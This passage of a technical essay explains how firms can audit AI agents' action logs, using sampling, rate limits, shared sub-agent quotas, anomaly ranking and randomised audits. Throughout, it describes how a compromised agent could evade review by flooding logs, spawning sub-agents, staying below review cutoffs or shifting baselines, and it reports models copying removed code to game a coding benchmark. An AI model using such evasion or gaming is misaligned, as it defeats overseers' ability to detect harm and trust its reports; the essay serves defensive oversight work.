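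A sample with no harmful actions found is also informative, though less than it seems. If the auditor recognized every harmful action she reviewed, a clean sample of 400 would let her rule out, with 95% confidence, that there were six or more harmful actions that day. If she recognized only 17% of them, she could rule out only 43 or more.

Estimates improve as samples accumulate, even when each day's chance of detection is low. Suppose several agents take 100 harmful actions over 20 days, so that stopping one agent does not end the problem. At 17% sensitivity, the auditor would expect to catch about seven of them, and her estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 37. That is imprecise, but the firm could use it to tell whether it has dozens of violations a month or thousands. The estimate applies only to the stratum she sampled, and she must have chosen the entries at random.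 The share of harm among the most suspicious-looking entries is a poor guide to the share among the rest.

The firm should also be careful about how it expresses the result, because the share of log entries that are harmful would fall tenfold on the day the agent began flooding the log to hide its actions. A manager who tracks that share could mistake this for an improvement. The number of harmful actions, or their share of a stratum that the agent has not flooded, would not fall.

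## Limiting how much an agent can do and record

A random sample of consequential actions loses most of its value if a compromised agent can add 9,000 harmless ones. A rate limit, a cap on how many actions or entries one source may produce in a period, can prevent this, but limiting the wrong thing can destroy evidence.

### Limit actions, not log entries

When an agent reaches a limit on actions, the payment system or mail gateway delays or refuses its further requests. If the limit is on log writing, the agent keeps working, but the logging system discards its further entries.

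Suppose the logging system keeps each agent's first 1,000 entries in an hour and drops the rest. An agent that uses up this limit by reading 1,000 files can then do anything until the next hour without leaving a record, so it no longer has to hide a theft among harmless entries. Hash-chaining would not reveal the missing entries, since the hashes cover only what the system stored.

A firm should therefore slow or stop the agent, but never its logging. If the logging system falls behind, the agent should wait for it to catch up, and if storage runs out, the agent should stop. Halting work because a disk is full is inconvenient, but otherwise the agent would be acting without any record.

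The payment system can keep an agent from filling the log with refused requests by holding a request until the agent has some allowance again, provided each agent can have only one request waiting.

### How a token bucket works

Tedesco and Aickelin used a token bucket to drop surplus alarms, but the same method can delay actions instead. Each agent has a bucket that holds at most $b$ tokens and gains them at a rate $r$. When the agent requests an action, the system takes three steps:

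1. It adds the tokens gained since it last updated the bucket, up to the maximum of $b$.
2. If the bucket holds at least one token, it removes one and lets the action go ahead.
3. Otherwise, it makes the agent wait until the bucket holds a whole token.

Suppose the bucket holds five tokens and gains one every 96 minutes, or 15 a day. An agent that starts the morning with a full bucket might have this day:

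| Time | Tokens available | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | Five payments | All go through, leaving no tokens |
| 10:00 | 0.625 | One payment | The agent waits |
| 10:36 | 1 | The same payment | It goes through, leaving no tokens |
| 17:00 | 4 | Three permission changes | All go through, leaving one token |

With a bucket of size $b$ and a refill rate of $r$, the agent can take at most $b + rt$ actions over any period of length $t$, which is 5 + 15 = 20 in 24 hours. A simpler counter that allowed 20 actions a day and reset at midnight would let the agent take 20 just before midnight and another 20 just after. The bucket size limits each burst, and the refill rate limits the long-run average.

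### Separate allowances and a shared logging system

Each agent needs its own allowance of actions. If the hypothetical firm's 200 agents shared 2,000 actions a day, one compromised agent could use them all in the morning and stop the other 199 from working.

The logging system also has limited capacity, which the agents should share fairly. Suppose it can store 1,000 entries a second, 199 agents write one entry a second each, and a compromised agent writes 5,000. If the system takes entries in order of arrival and drops what it cannot store, it loses about 81% of each agent's entries. If it takes entries from each agent in turn, it stores all 199 entries from the other agents and 801 from the compromised one. That agent then has to wait before it can do more.

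### The super producer

Computer security researchers studied this problem before AI agents were common. Auditing tools can record a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines tools that send every program's events to one shared collector. A "super producer", the paper's term for a program that generates a very large number of events in a short time, can overload that collector. The collector then either drops events, including those from other programs, or takes computing power away from the rest of the machine.

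On 32-core machines, a super producer caused Sysdig, a commercial tool, to lose almost 99% of events. LTTng lost between 60% and 72%, and Linux Audit lost nearly all. The researchers also ran two web applications for different users on one server. Heavy traffic to one application overloaded the collector while a simulated attacker broke into the other. With each of the three tools, at least 107 of 120 attacks left no record of the attacker's connection. These losses fall outside the earlier definition of log flooding because the record is no longer intact.

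Limiting the busy application's processor time did not help, because the application stayed within its limit while the collector did the extra work. The three tools still lost between 52% and 99% of events on 32-core physical machines with the largest buffers those machines could support. Jiang and colleagues also rejected a threshold on each program's events, because a suitable level is hard to choose and an attacker could divide the load among several programs.

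The proposed remedy, NoDrop, isolates each program's data. Every thread (a strand of work within a program) has its own buffer and processes its own events with its own share of computing power. When the buffer fills up, the thread pauses until it has processed them, so a super producer mainly slows itself. NoDrop lost no events, and all 120 attacks left a record. On average, it added 6.58% overhead to applications compared with Linux without auditing, and its overhead was 6.30% lower than Sysdig's. The overhead was about a third in one file-heavy test and 35% for basic operating-system tasks, where Sysdig's was about the same.

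*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter design, OmniLog, which moves each log entry to protected memory before the event it records can go ahead. OmniLog slowed applications by an average of 3.2% on one type of processor and 3.6% on another. Linux's standard tool slowed applications by as much as 261% when it logged every system call.

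Lost entries remain a problem. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found that other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of entries under heavy load, while their own, Nitro, lost almost none. They criticise hardware-based designs such as NoDrop for slowing busy systems and requiring special equipment, although Jiang and colleagues say that most recent Intel processors have the necessary feature. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested five tools on common workloads with no attacker. The four that build graphs of how events are connected lost 90% to 100% of entries in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, which writes a plain stream of events, lost none.

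An agent's own log is much easier to keep complete. The hypothetical firm's agents write fewer than one entry a second on average, and about six a second during the flood, whereas the super producer generated more than a million events a second. The firm can make each agent wait until the system has stored its latest entry while barely slowing it down. The risk of losing entries is greater if the firm also records the system calls that each tool call triggers.

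### A cap of 20 actions a day

Suppose the firm allows each agent 20 consequential actions a day, four times the usual number. The compromised agent takes five harmful actions, so it can add only 15 harmless ones. The register grows from 1,000 entries to 1,015, and an auditor who samples 400 of them still has about a 92% chance of reading at least one harmful action.

The cap fails if the agent can start sub-agents with their own caps. With 600 sub-agents, it could add another 12,000 harmless actions, and the auditor's chance would fall to about 14%.

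| What the agent can add | Register entries | Chance of reading a harmful action | Chance of catching one at 17% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 92% | 30% |
| 15 actions, under the cap | 1,015 | 92% | 29% |
| 9,000 actions, with no cap | 10,000 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 12,015 actions, with 600 separately capped sub-agents | 13,015 | 14% | 2.6% |

The cap also helps an auditor who reads two random actions from each agent. Her chance of reading a harmful one rises from 19% to 45% when the compromised agent can add only 15 harmless actions instead of 45.

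### Charging sub-agents to their parent

Sub-agents must therefore draw on their parent's quota. If the compromised agent and all its descendants share 20 actions a day, the auditor's chance stays at 92% however many sub-agents there are. A rule that no child may have a higher limit than its parent would not be enough, because 600 children could all comply with it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, adds the necessary condition. If a parent has $q$ actions left and gives its concurrent children allowances of $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$, then

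$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \le q$$

A firm can divide an agent's allowance of actions among its child agents in advance. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a parent lends its children "fuel" from its own supply, and the system refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. Alternatively, each action by a child can also reduce the parent's balance, as spending does in *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents. Dividing the allowance prevents one child from using up another's share, but a child may run out while its sibling has actions to spare.

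Balances are easy to get wrong when several agents use them at once. If one action is left and two child agents check the balance at the same moment, both may see that they can act and do so. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents exceeded their spending budgets, and links 11 cases in the wider catalogue to this kind of parallel delegation. In a test that reproduced the problem, the agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock, and in none of the 30 runs with a lock that let only one child at a time check and change the balance.

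A lost reply can cause the same problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of two workers, A and B, each allowed one payment. B makes its payment, but A sends a payment request and gets no reply. The controlling program treats A as failed and returns its allowance to the parent. B uses that allowance for another payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two. Zhu and Wang's system keeps A's allowance reserved until it has proof that the payment did not happen. If it never gets proof, it cancels the allowance permanently, which wastes some of the allowance but keeps the limit intact.

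To charge the right quota, the payment system needs to know which agent is asking and where its authority came from. The firm has to keep several records that the agents cannot write themselves:

- **Identity:** Each sub-agent needs its own login, so that it cannot pass as a new, unrelated agent. *L3M* places a child's name under its parent's, which lets an auditor find a whole family of agents with one search.
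- **Chain of authority:** *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for secure delegation, keeps a signed record that leads from the person who gave the task through every agent to the latest sub-agent.
- **Allowance:** The record has to show how much each agent received, from whom, and how much is left. AOS also includes an expiry time and whether anyone has revoked the permission.
- **Action number:** Zhu and Wang give each operation a fixed identifier so that the system counts a repeated request only once.

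These records also help the auditor. If 600 sub-agents each make one permission change, she can trace all the changes back to Agent 112.

### What agent platforms limit in 2026

Agent platforms limit how many sub-agents can run at once and how deeply they can nest. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents and 20 running at a time by default. It sets no limit on the total over a session, so an agent could start 600 in 30 batches of 20. Sessions with the "ultracode" setting, which plans work for large groups of agents, have no limit on how many sub-agents run at once. For Claude Code's scripted workflows, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives limits of 16 agents at a time and 1,000 per run.

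In May 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had default limits of six open agent threads and one layer of sub-agents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has default limits of five layers and five active children per agent, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Four full layers would contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 sub-agents, so the example's figure of 600 is plausible.

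Step limits can multiply in the same way. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, each sub-agent gets half its parent's step limit by default, and five can run in parallel. Together, they can take two and a half times as many steps as their parent's limit allows. Claude Code lets users set a turn limit for each sub-agent, but a parent can resume a sub-agent that has reached its limit.

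Spending limits come closer to a quota that an agent shares with its sub-agents. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an optional dollar cap that covers every thread in a session, and Anthropic confirms that this includes sub-agents. The system checks the total before each model request, so the session can overspend by at most one request per thread. At the earlier estimate of 2.2 cents a step, a $10 budget would pay for about 450 steps, far too few for a flood of 450,000.

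A cap limits spending only for the period and the agents it covers. When a firm sets a budget for a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, each session gets the full amount, so 100 sessions could spend 100 times as much. A separate spending cap in Anthropic's software for building agents counts only one call's spending and resets when someone clears the conversation. A firm that wants a daily limit has to keep the running total itself.

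None of these settings counts consequential actions. An agent could make hundreds of harmless permission changes for a few dollars, so the firm also needs limits in the systems that carry out such actions.

### Reaching a limit as a warning

An agent that reaches its limit may be busy, broken or hiding something, so the firm should investigate. If each agent's actions were independent and averaged five a day, one of the firm's 200 agents would reach the limit of 20 about once in 40 years. Real work is less regular, so honest agents will reach the limit much more often, but it should still be uncommon.

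The check takes little work. If the auditor reads all 20 of the compromised agent's actions, she will read the five harmful ones. At 17% sensitivity, she has a 61% chance of recognising at least one, twice her chance with a random sample of 400. A careful agent would therefore stop at 19 actions to avoid the check, and this would also limit its filler.

The agent should stay paused until someone has looked at its log. When a session reaches its budget, Anthropic's system pauses it, keeps its history and reports the reason. Work resumes only after someone changes or removes the budget. By contrast, a Claude Code workflow paused by a subscription's usage limit can continue automatically once the limit resets, according to Anthropic. This is convenient for managing costs, but in a security control it would let a flood resume before anyone had investigated.

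If a sub-agent reaches the limit, the auditor should look at the whole family, since other members may have used most of the allowance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) leaves open how a sub-agent's violations should count against a budget shared by all of an organisation's agents, because the answer depends on whom the organisation holds responsible.

### Busy days, slow floods and disruption

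Some honest agents will need more than 20 actions. If an accounts agent with the token bucket described earlier has 60 invoices to pay at the end of the month, it can pay five immediately, but the other 55 will take 88 hours, which is an unreasonable delay for suppliers.

The firm could set a higher cap. With a cap of 80, the compromised agent could add 75 harmless actions, and the auditor's chance of reading a harmful one would still be 90%. With a cap of 200, it would be 87%. A loose cap is enough to stop a very large flood when she samples from the whole register, but it protects her less if she reads a fixed number of actions from each agent. The firm can give accounts agents a higher cap than others, and a person can approve a temporary increase, but the agent must not be able to approve its own.

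Many compromised agents could also flood the register together while each stays within its cap. If all 200 used their full allowance of 20 actions, the register would contain 4,000 actions, and the auditor's chance of reading at least one of five harmful ones would fall to 41%. That is much worse than 92%, but the cap prevents it from falling further as long as she keeps reading 400 actions and nobody adds more agents.

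Spreading the harm over several days does not help the agent much. If it takes one harmful action and 19 harmless ones on each of five days, the auditor still has a 92% chance of reading at least one harmful action by the end of the fifth day, although she may find it later. A slow increase in activity is more dangerous if the firm bases each cap on the agent's recent average, because the increase also raises the cap. The firm should set caps according to the job and review them when the job changes.

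An attacker may also use limits to disrupt honest work. A compromised agent could ask an honest one to make 20 pointless permission changes, using up the honest agent's allowance for the day. The firm can prevent this by counting the actions against the allowance of the agent that requested them, using the same delegation records as for sub-agents. A hijacked sub-agent can still use up the allowance it shares with the other sub-agents of the same parent. Anthropic's session budgets have no separate caps for individual threads, so one thread can use the whole budget. Reserving part of the allowance for each sub-agent would protect the others but leave some of it unused.

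## Ranking entries by how unusual or risky they look

Rate limits keep the hypothetical firm's register at about 1,000 consequential actions a day, but the auditor can still read only half of them. A random sample gives a routine $40 refund the same chance of selection as a $40,000 payment to a new supplier. Instead, a program could score every entry by how unusual or risky it looks, and she could start with the highest scores. A good ranking lets her find more harm in the same amount of reading, but an agent may be able to predict or influence it.

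### Anomaly scores and risk scores

An anomaly score measures how unusual an entry looks compared with past behaviour. To calculate it, a program needs a baseline, which describes what is normal, and a way to measure distance from that baseline. If an agent's past payments average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a simple score for a payment of $x$ is

$$\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

With an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $200, a $600 payment scores 0.5 and a $1,300 payment scores 4.

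Most entries have several features, such as the amount, the time of day and the number of earlier payments to the same account. A program can treat each entry as a point in space, with one dimension for each feature. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a method that averages $n$ past points to find their centre,

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i$$

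and flags a new entry $\mathbf{x}$ if its distance from the centre, $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}\rVert$, is above a threshold.

A baseline can also describe the order of an agent's steps. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that learns from normal runs which tools an agent calls and in what sequence. In its example, a clinic's agent looks up a patient's symptoms before recommending a department. The program flags a run that skips the lookup, or one that follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. The program needs only the tool calls that a gateway records, so it does not rely on the agent's account of its reasoning.

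A risk score estimates how much damage an action could do, whether or not the action is unusual.

| Action | Anomaly score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a project file | Low | Low |
| Searching a public website for the first time | High | Low |
| Paying the monthly salaries | Low | High |
| Giving an outside account access to the customer database | High | High |

A firm can rank entries by expected loss, which is the probability that an action is harmful multiplied by the damage it would do. If a $4,800 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is $96. A $50,000 payment with a 0.1% chance has an expected loss of $50, so the auditor should review the smaller payment first. The damage is often easy to estimate, but the probability is hard to judge because most firms have seen few harmful actions by agents.

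### Why most alerts are false

The simplest way to use a score is to raise an alert whenever it passes a threshold. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful entries and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. That sounds accurate, but nearly all its alerts will be false because benign entries are so much more common. If a share $p$ of entries is harmful, and the detector flags a share $s$ of harmful entries and $f$ of benign ones, the share of alerts that are real is

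$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

At the hypothetical firm, $p$ is 0.01% on an ordinary day and 0.001% after the flood.

| | Ordinary day | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False alerts | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Harmful entries among 500 alerts read in random order | About 4.5 | 0.45 |

On an ordinary day the auditor can read almost every alert. After the flood she can read only a tenth of them, so she finds a tenth as much harm, even though the detector is as accurate as before. This assumes that filler entries trigger the detector as often as other benign entries do.

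People tend to overlook the rarity of what they are looking for, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one benign record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would soon ignore them all. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems more than the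 detection rate does. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the problem remains and that it is still unclear how low the rate has to be.

For half of the firm's alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one benign entry in 11,000 on an ordinary day, or one in 111,000 after the flood. Few detectors are likely to be that accurate. Catching every harmful entry instead of 90% of them would add only half a true alert a day. Raising $p$ is much easier than improving the detector, because the firm can run the same detector on the register alone, where it would produce 4.5 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

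### Reading from the top of a ranked list

If the auditor reads the highest-scoring entries first, the number of alerts matters less than how many benign entries score higher than a harmful one. Suppose a share $u$ of the $N$ ordinary entries and a share $v$ of the $F$ filler entries do. The harmful entry's place in the list is then about

$$1 + uN + vF$$

If $u$ is 0.5%, 250 of the 50,000 ordinary entries rank above the harmful entry. It is 251st, so an auditor who reads the top 500 entries will reach it. If no filler scores higher, it stays 251st whether the agent adds 450,000 filler entries or 45 million. This is the main advantage of a strict ranking over reading alerts in random order.

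A flood can still work if some of the filler scores higher than the harmful entries, or if the filler shifts the baseline so that the harmful entries score lower. In the example, if 0.5% of the 450,000 filler entries outscored the harmful entry, it would fall to 2,501st place. The auditor would reach it only if no more than 249 filler entries outscored it.

High-scoring filler is easier to notice than a flood of ordinary file reads. If hundreds of the day's most suspicious entries come from one agent, the auditor has good reason to investigate that agent, even if every entry she has read is harmless. The firm can also limit how many entries each agent has in the main list and give her a separate list of agents that exceed the limit. This would keep one agent from crowding out the other 199, though its harmful entries might be among those left off the main list.

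*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tests a way to rank agents' actions without specifying in advance what counts as misbehaviour. A language model describes each tool call in general terms, and a program places similar descriptions close together on a map. The program then looks for areas where one group of runs, such as one model's attempts at a test given to several models, has more actions than the others. It suggests a reading order that favours these areas but keeps successive picks far apart on the map. Thousands of nearly identical filler entries should therefore take up few places near the top.

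They measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour in three coding tests.

| Test | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

In Commit0, agents had to rewrite code that the test had removed, but the original was still in the project's version history. Zhong and colleagues discovered that several models were copying the original code after they saw a cluster of version-history searches by one model, MiniMax-M2.5, on the map. After the maintainers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. An AI judge might have missed the copying. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick in SWE-bench, it found nothing suspicious until they gave it a report of the issue.

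These results are encouraging, but the misbehaviour was fairly common, at 1.1% of the relevant actions in ImpossibleBench and 2.0% in SWE-bench. Only 0.01% of the hypothetical firm's ordinary log entries are harmful. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. Their method also loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often, and many of the differences it highlights are just different ways of working. It is therefore better suited to finding one model's repeated misbehaviour than to finding a single theft.

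### Baselines that no single agent can move

A baseline has to change as agents' work changes. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, note that a fixed baseline eventually becomes inaccurate, but one that updates continually can come to treat a gradual increase in harmful activity as normal. This is an old problem. SRI listed slow movement to a new norm as a weakness in its slides on NIDES, a program that compared each user's recent behaviour with a longer history. Its suggested remedies included baselines for groups of users, tests for long-term trends and fixed rules against certain actions.

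Kloft and Laskov studied how far an attacker can move the centre of a baseline by adding data. They found that the attacker could move it easily when its share of the data was unlimited, but that capping this share put a strict upper limit on the shift. Their experiments with real web traffic supported the result.

A simplified calculation shows why the cap helps. Suppose one agent supplies a share $\nu$ of the data, the other agents' entries average out at the true centre, and the program learns only from entries within a distance $r$ of the current centre. If the centre has moved by $d$, the agent's own entries can average at most $d + r$ from the true centre. The shift can therefore settle no further away than $\nu(d+r)$, which gives

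$$d \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

If the firm weights its 200 agents equally, $\nu$ is 0.5% and the centre can move by only about 0.5% of $r$. If it weights every entry equally, the flooding agent supplies 90% of the data and the limit is about nine times $r$, which offers no protection. The firm should therefore give each agent the same weight however much it writes, and count sub-agents' entries as their parent's.

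A single baseline for all 200 agents would be too crude, because a normal day for an accounts agent would be very strange for a customer-service agent. The firm can group agents by job, but smaller groups give each member more influence over the baseline. In a group of ten, one agent could move the centre by up to 11% of $r$. For important measures, such as the size of payments, a person could approve each change to the baseline, which would take little time if changes were rare.

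### Harm just below the cut

Even a stable ranking has a weakness if the auditor always reads from the top and stops at the same place. Suppose she reads the 400 largest of the day's 600 payments, and the smallest of these is usually about $900. An agent that knows this can avoid review by keeping each theft below $900. The firm should assume that the agent knows the cutoff, as Kloft and Laskov do in their analysis.

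If auditors read every payment of $900 or more, any theft they miss is worth less than $900. Choosing payments by anomaly score sets no such limit, because a large improper payment scores low if it resembles the agent's usual payments.

The auditor can remove the safe area below the cut by varying what she reads. Suppose she has time each day to check either all payments or all permission changes, and an attacker can steal $3,000 through a payment or gain $1,000 by granting access to an outsider. If she always checks payments, the attacker takes the $1,000. If she always checks permissions, the attacker takes the $3,000. If she checks payments with probability $q$, the attacker can expect

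$$3{,}000\,(1-q)\ \text{from the theft, or}\quad 1{,}000\,q\ \text{from the access}$$

These are equal when $q$ is three quarters. Even an attacker who knows $q$ then gains $750 on average from either choice, less than under either fixed rule.

### A game against an attacker who knows the policy

Real systems have many kinds of alert and many possible attacks. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, model them as a game between a defender and an attacker, each with a limited budget. A round lasts half an hour in their experiments and has four steps:

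1. Normal activity sets off false alerts of various types.
2. The attacker, who can see every alert and knows the defender's policy, chooses which attacks to carry out.
3. The attacks set off more alerts, which mix with the false ones.
4. The defender, who sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting, decides how many of each to investigate and picks them at random within each type.

If $N_t$ alerts of type $t$ are waiting, an attack caused $S_t$ of them, and the defender investigates $\alpha_t$, the attack escapes with probability

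$$\prod_t \frac{\binom{N_t-S_t}{\alpha_t}}{\binom{N_t}{\alpha_t}}$$

This is the hypergeometric formula for a random sample, applied to each type of alert. For the same number of investigations, a defender is more likely to catch an attack by choosing the type in which the attack's alerts make up the largest share. In the intrusion data, one attack caused four alerts of a type with about 1,600 false alerts per round, and ten of a type with about 17,400. Investigating 100 alerts of the first type would catch the attack 23% of the time, and investigating 100 of the second would catch it less than 6% of the time.

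The attacker gains whatever the defender loses from each undetected attack. The defender wants the policy that loses least against the attacker's best response. There are too many policies to compare them all, so Tong and colleagues use the double-oracle method, which starts with a few policies for each side and adds better ones.

In the earlier choice between payments and permissions, suppose the defender starts with only "check payments" and the attacker with only "steal". The attacker's best response is to grant access instead, so the method adds that option. The defender's best response to granting access is to check permissions, so the method adds that too. It then solves the game with two options for each side, and the solution is for the defender to check payments three quarters of the time. Neither side can do better with a new option, so the method stops.

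Each side's best response in the full game is hard to find, so Tong and colleagues train neural networks to approximate it through trial and error. The defender's network takes the current number of alerts of each type and divides the budget among the types. The defender's final policy is to pick one of several such networks at random, each with an assigned probability. The process usually took fewer than 15 rounds of adding networks. *SAC-AP* (2022) later applied a different learning algorithm to the same kind of game.

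For the intrusion test, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, a widely used detector, on recorded network traffic. They multiplied the false alerts by 100 to represent a larger network, which gave about 92,000 per round, and the defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500. The learned policy did about 50% better than dividing the budget equally among alert types, and equal division did much better than following Suricata's priorities. About 48,000 false alerts per round had top priority, so a defender following those priorities never got past them, and four of the seven attacks set off no top-priority alerts.

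In the second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically reduced losses by at least 25% compared with the alternatives. One alternative was the method from *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which models a similar game for audits of database use. That method did 8% to 13% better than the learned policy against a simple attacker who always chose the most valuable fraud, but a more careful attacker could raise the method's losses by nearly 18%. The learned policy therefore does somewhat worse against simple attackers but protects better against careful ones. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, the learned policy did only about 5% worse in the intrusion test and less than 10% worse in the fraud test.

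The results assume that an inspection always reveals the attack, as in the earlier audit games, and that false alerts come from normal users at rates the defender already knows. Both assumptions make the results less directly applicable to log flooding. A flooding agent would change the false-alert rates, so the firm would need to include floods in the training and cap their size. The case for randomising does not depend on either assumption, because any fixed order leaves some entries that nobody will read.

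### Rules that choose what an AI auditor reads

Ranking can also save an AI auditor's time. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a selective audit in which rules choose the pending actions that a language model judges. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command with certain contents. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. The system flags a run if the model labels one action malicious or three actions suspicious.

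The same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. It kept a revision only if it improved the score

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - 0.1\,\frac{C}{C_0}$$

Here TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, and $C/C_0$ is token use relative to the starting rules. On new tasks, the revised system flagged 72.8% of harmful runs, up from 37.0% for the starting version.

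The test set contained 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones, a higher share of harmful runs than any ordinary firm would see. The hypothetical firm's agents run about 2,000 sessions a day. Suppose one session contains all five harmful actions, the error rates stay the same, and the human auditor can investigate 100 alarms a day.

| | Audit of every action | Audit of selected actions |
|---|---|---|
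| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Share of alarms that are real in the test | 89% | 94% |
| False alarms per day at the firm | 236 | 118 |
| Share of alarms that are real at the firm | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Chance that the auditor investigates the harmful session | 34% | 61% |

The selective audit flags fewer harmful runs, but it raises half as many false alarms, so the auditor is much more likely to reach the harmful run that matters. The token savings might also be larger at the firm. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the savings were more than 80% on two simulated systems, mostly because the rules selected almost nothing in harmless runs.

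Real base rates would also change how a firm should tune such a system. The score $J$ gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. At this firm, one more point of detection would catch an extra 0.01 harmful sessions a day, while one more point of false alarms would add 20 investigations. The firm would have to give false alarms far more weight, or it could select rules that work well in tests but overwhelm the auditor in use.

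The detection rates are uncertain. The model's provider refused to process some traces because of their content, and the system counted each refusal as a flag. Without those flags, the selective audit would have detected at least 55.6% of harmful runs and the full audit at least 64.2%. The false alarm rate also varied, reaching 24.2% on another set of runs. A firm should measure both rates on its own agents' work before relying on them.

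### Dividing the review budget

Tax authorities have long combined ranked and random audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year and selects others because they look likely to contain errors. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train one of the systems that rank returns. If it learned only from returns that already looked suspicious, it would know little about errors in the others.

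Henderson and colleagues used past IRS audits to compare several ways of choosing 600 returns a year. The first two methods in the table estimated underreporting with a model trained on the audited returns.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Average error in the estimate of underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
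| Random choice that favours high-risk returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
| Fully random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced the error by more than half. It also reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference within the study's margin of uncertainty. The third method gives every return some chance of selection and gives riskier returns a higher one. Its estimates were right on average but varied a lot between runs, so one year's figure could be far off. The comparison used old tax returns, so it could not show how taxpayers would respond to a new method.

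The hypothetical firm can divide its reading in the same way. Suppose the 300 highest-scoring entries in the register normally include 80% of harmful actions, and the top 500 include 90%. The table shows the auditor's chance of reading a particular harmful action.

| How she uses 500 reads | The ranking works | The agent stays below the cut |
|---|---|---|
| The top 500 | 90% | 0% |
| The top 300, then 200 at random from the other 700 | 86% | 29% |
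| 500 at random | 50% | 50% |

The mixed plan gives up only four percentage points when the ranking works. If an agent has learned to avoid the top of the list and takes five harmful actions that all rank below the cut, the auditor still has an 81% chance of reading at least one of them.

The random share also reveals how well the ranking works. Each harmful action she finds in it stands for 3.5, because she read 200 of 700. If she finds 40 harmful actions near the top of the list over a month and 6 in the random share, she can estimate the total as

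$$40 + 6 \times 3.5 = 61$$

The ranking would then have placed about two thirds of the harmful actions among the entries she was sure to read. This assumes that she recognises harm equally well in both groups, which planted cases can test. If the proportion falls from one month to the next, agents may have learned to stay below the cutoff, or their work may have changed in ways the scoring doesn't account for.

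The firm should use what the auditor finds in the random share to improve the scores, and keep drawing that share even afterward. It also has to limit each agent's influence on the baseline, or a flood could change the ranking before she reads the first entry.
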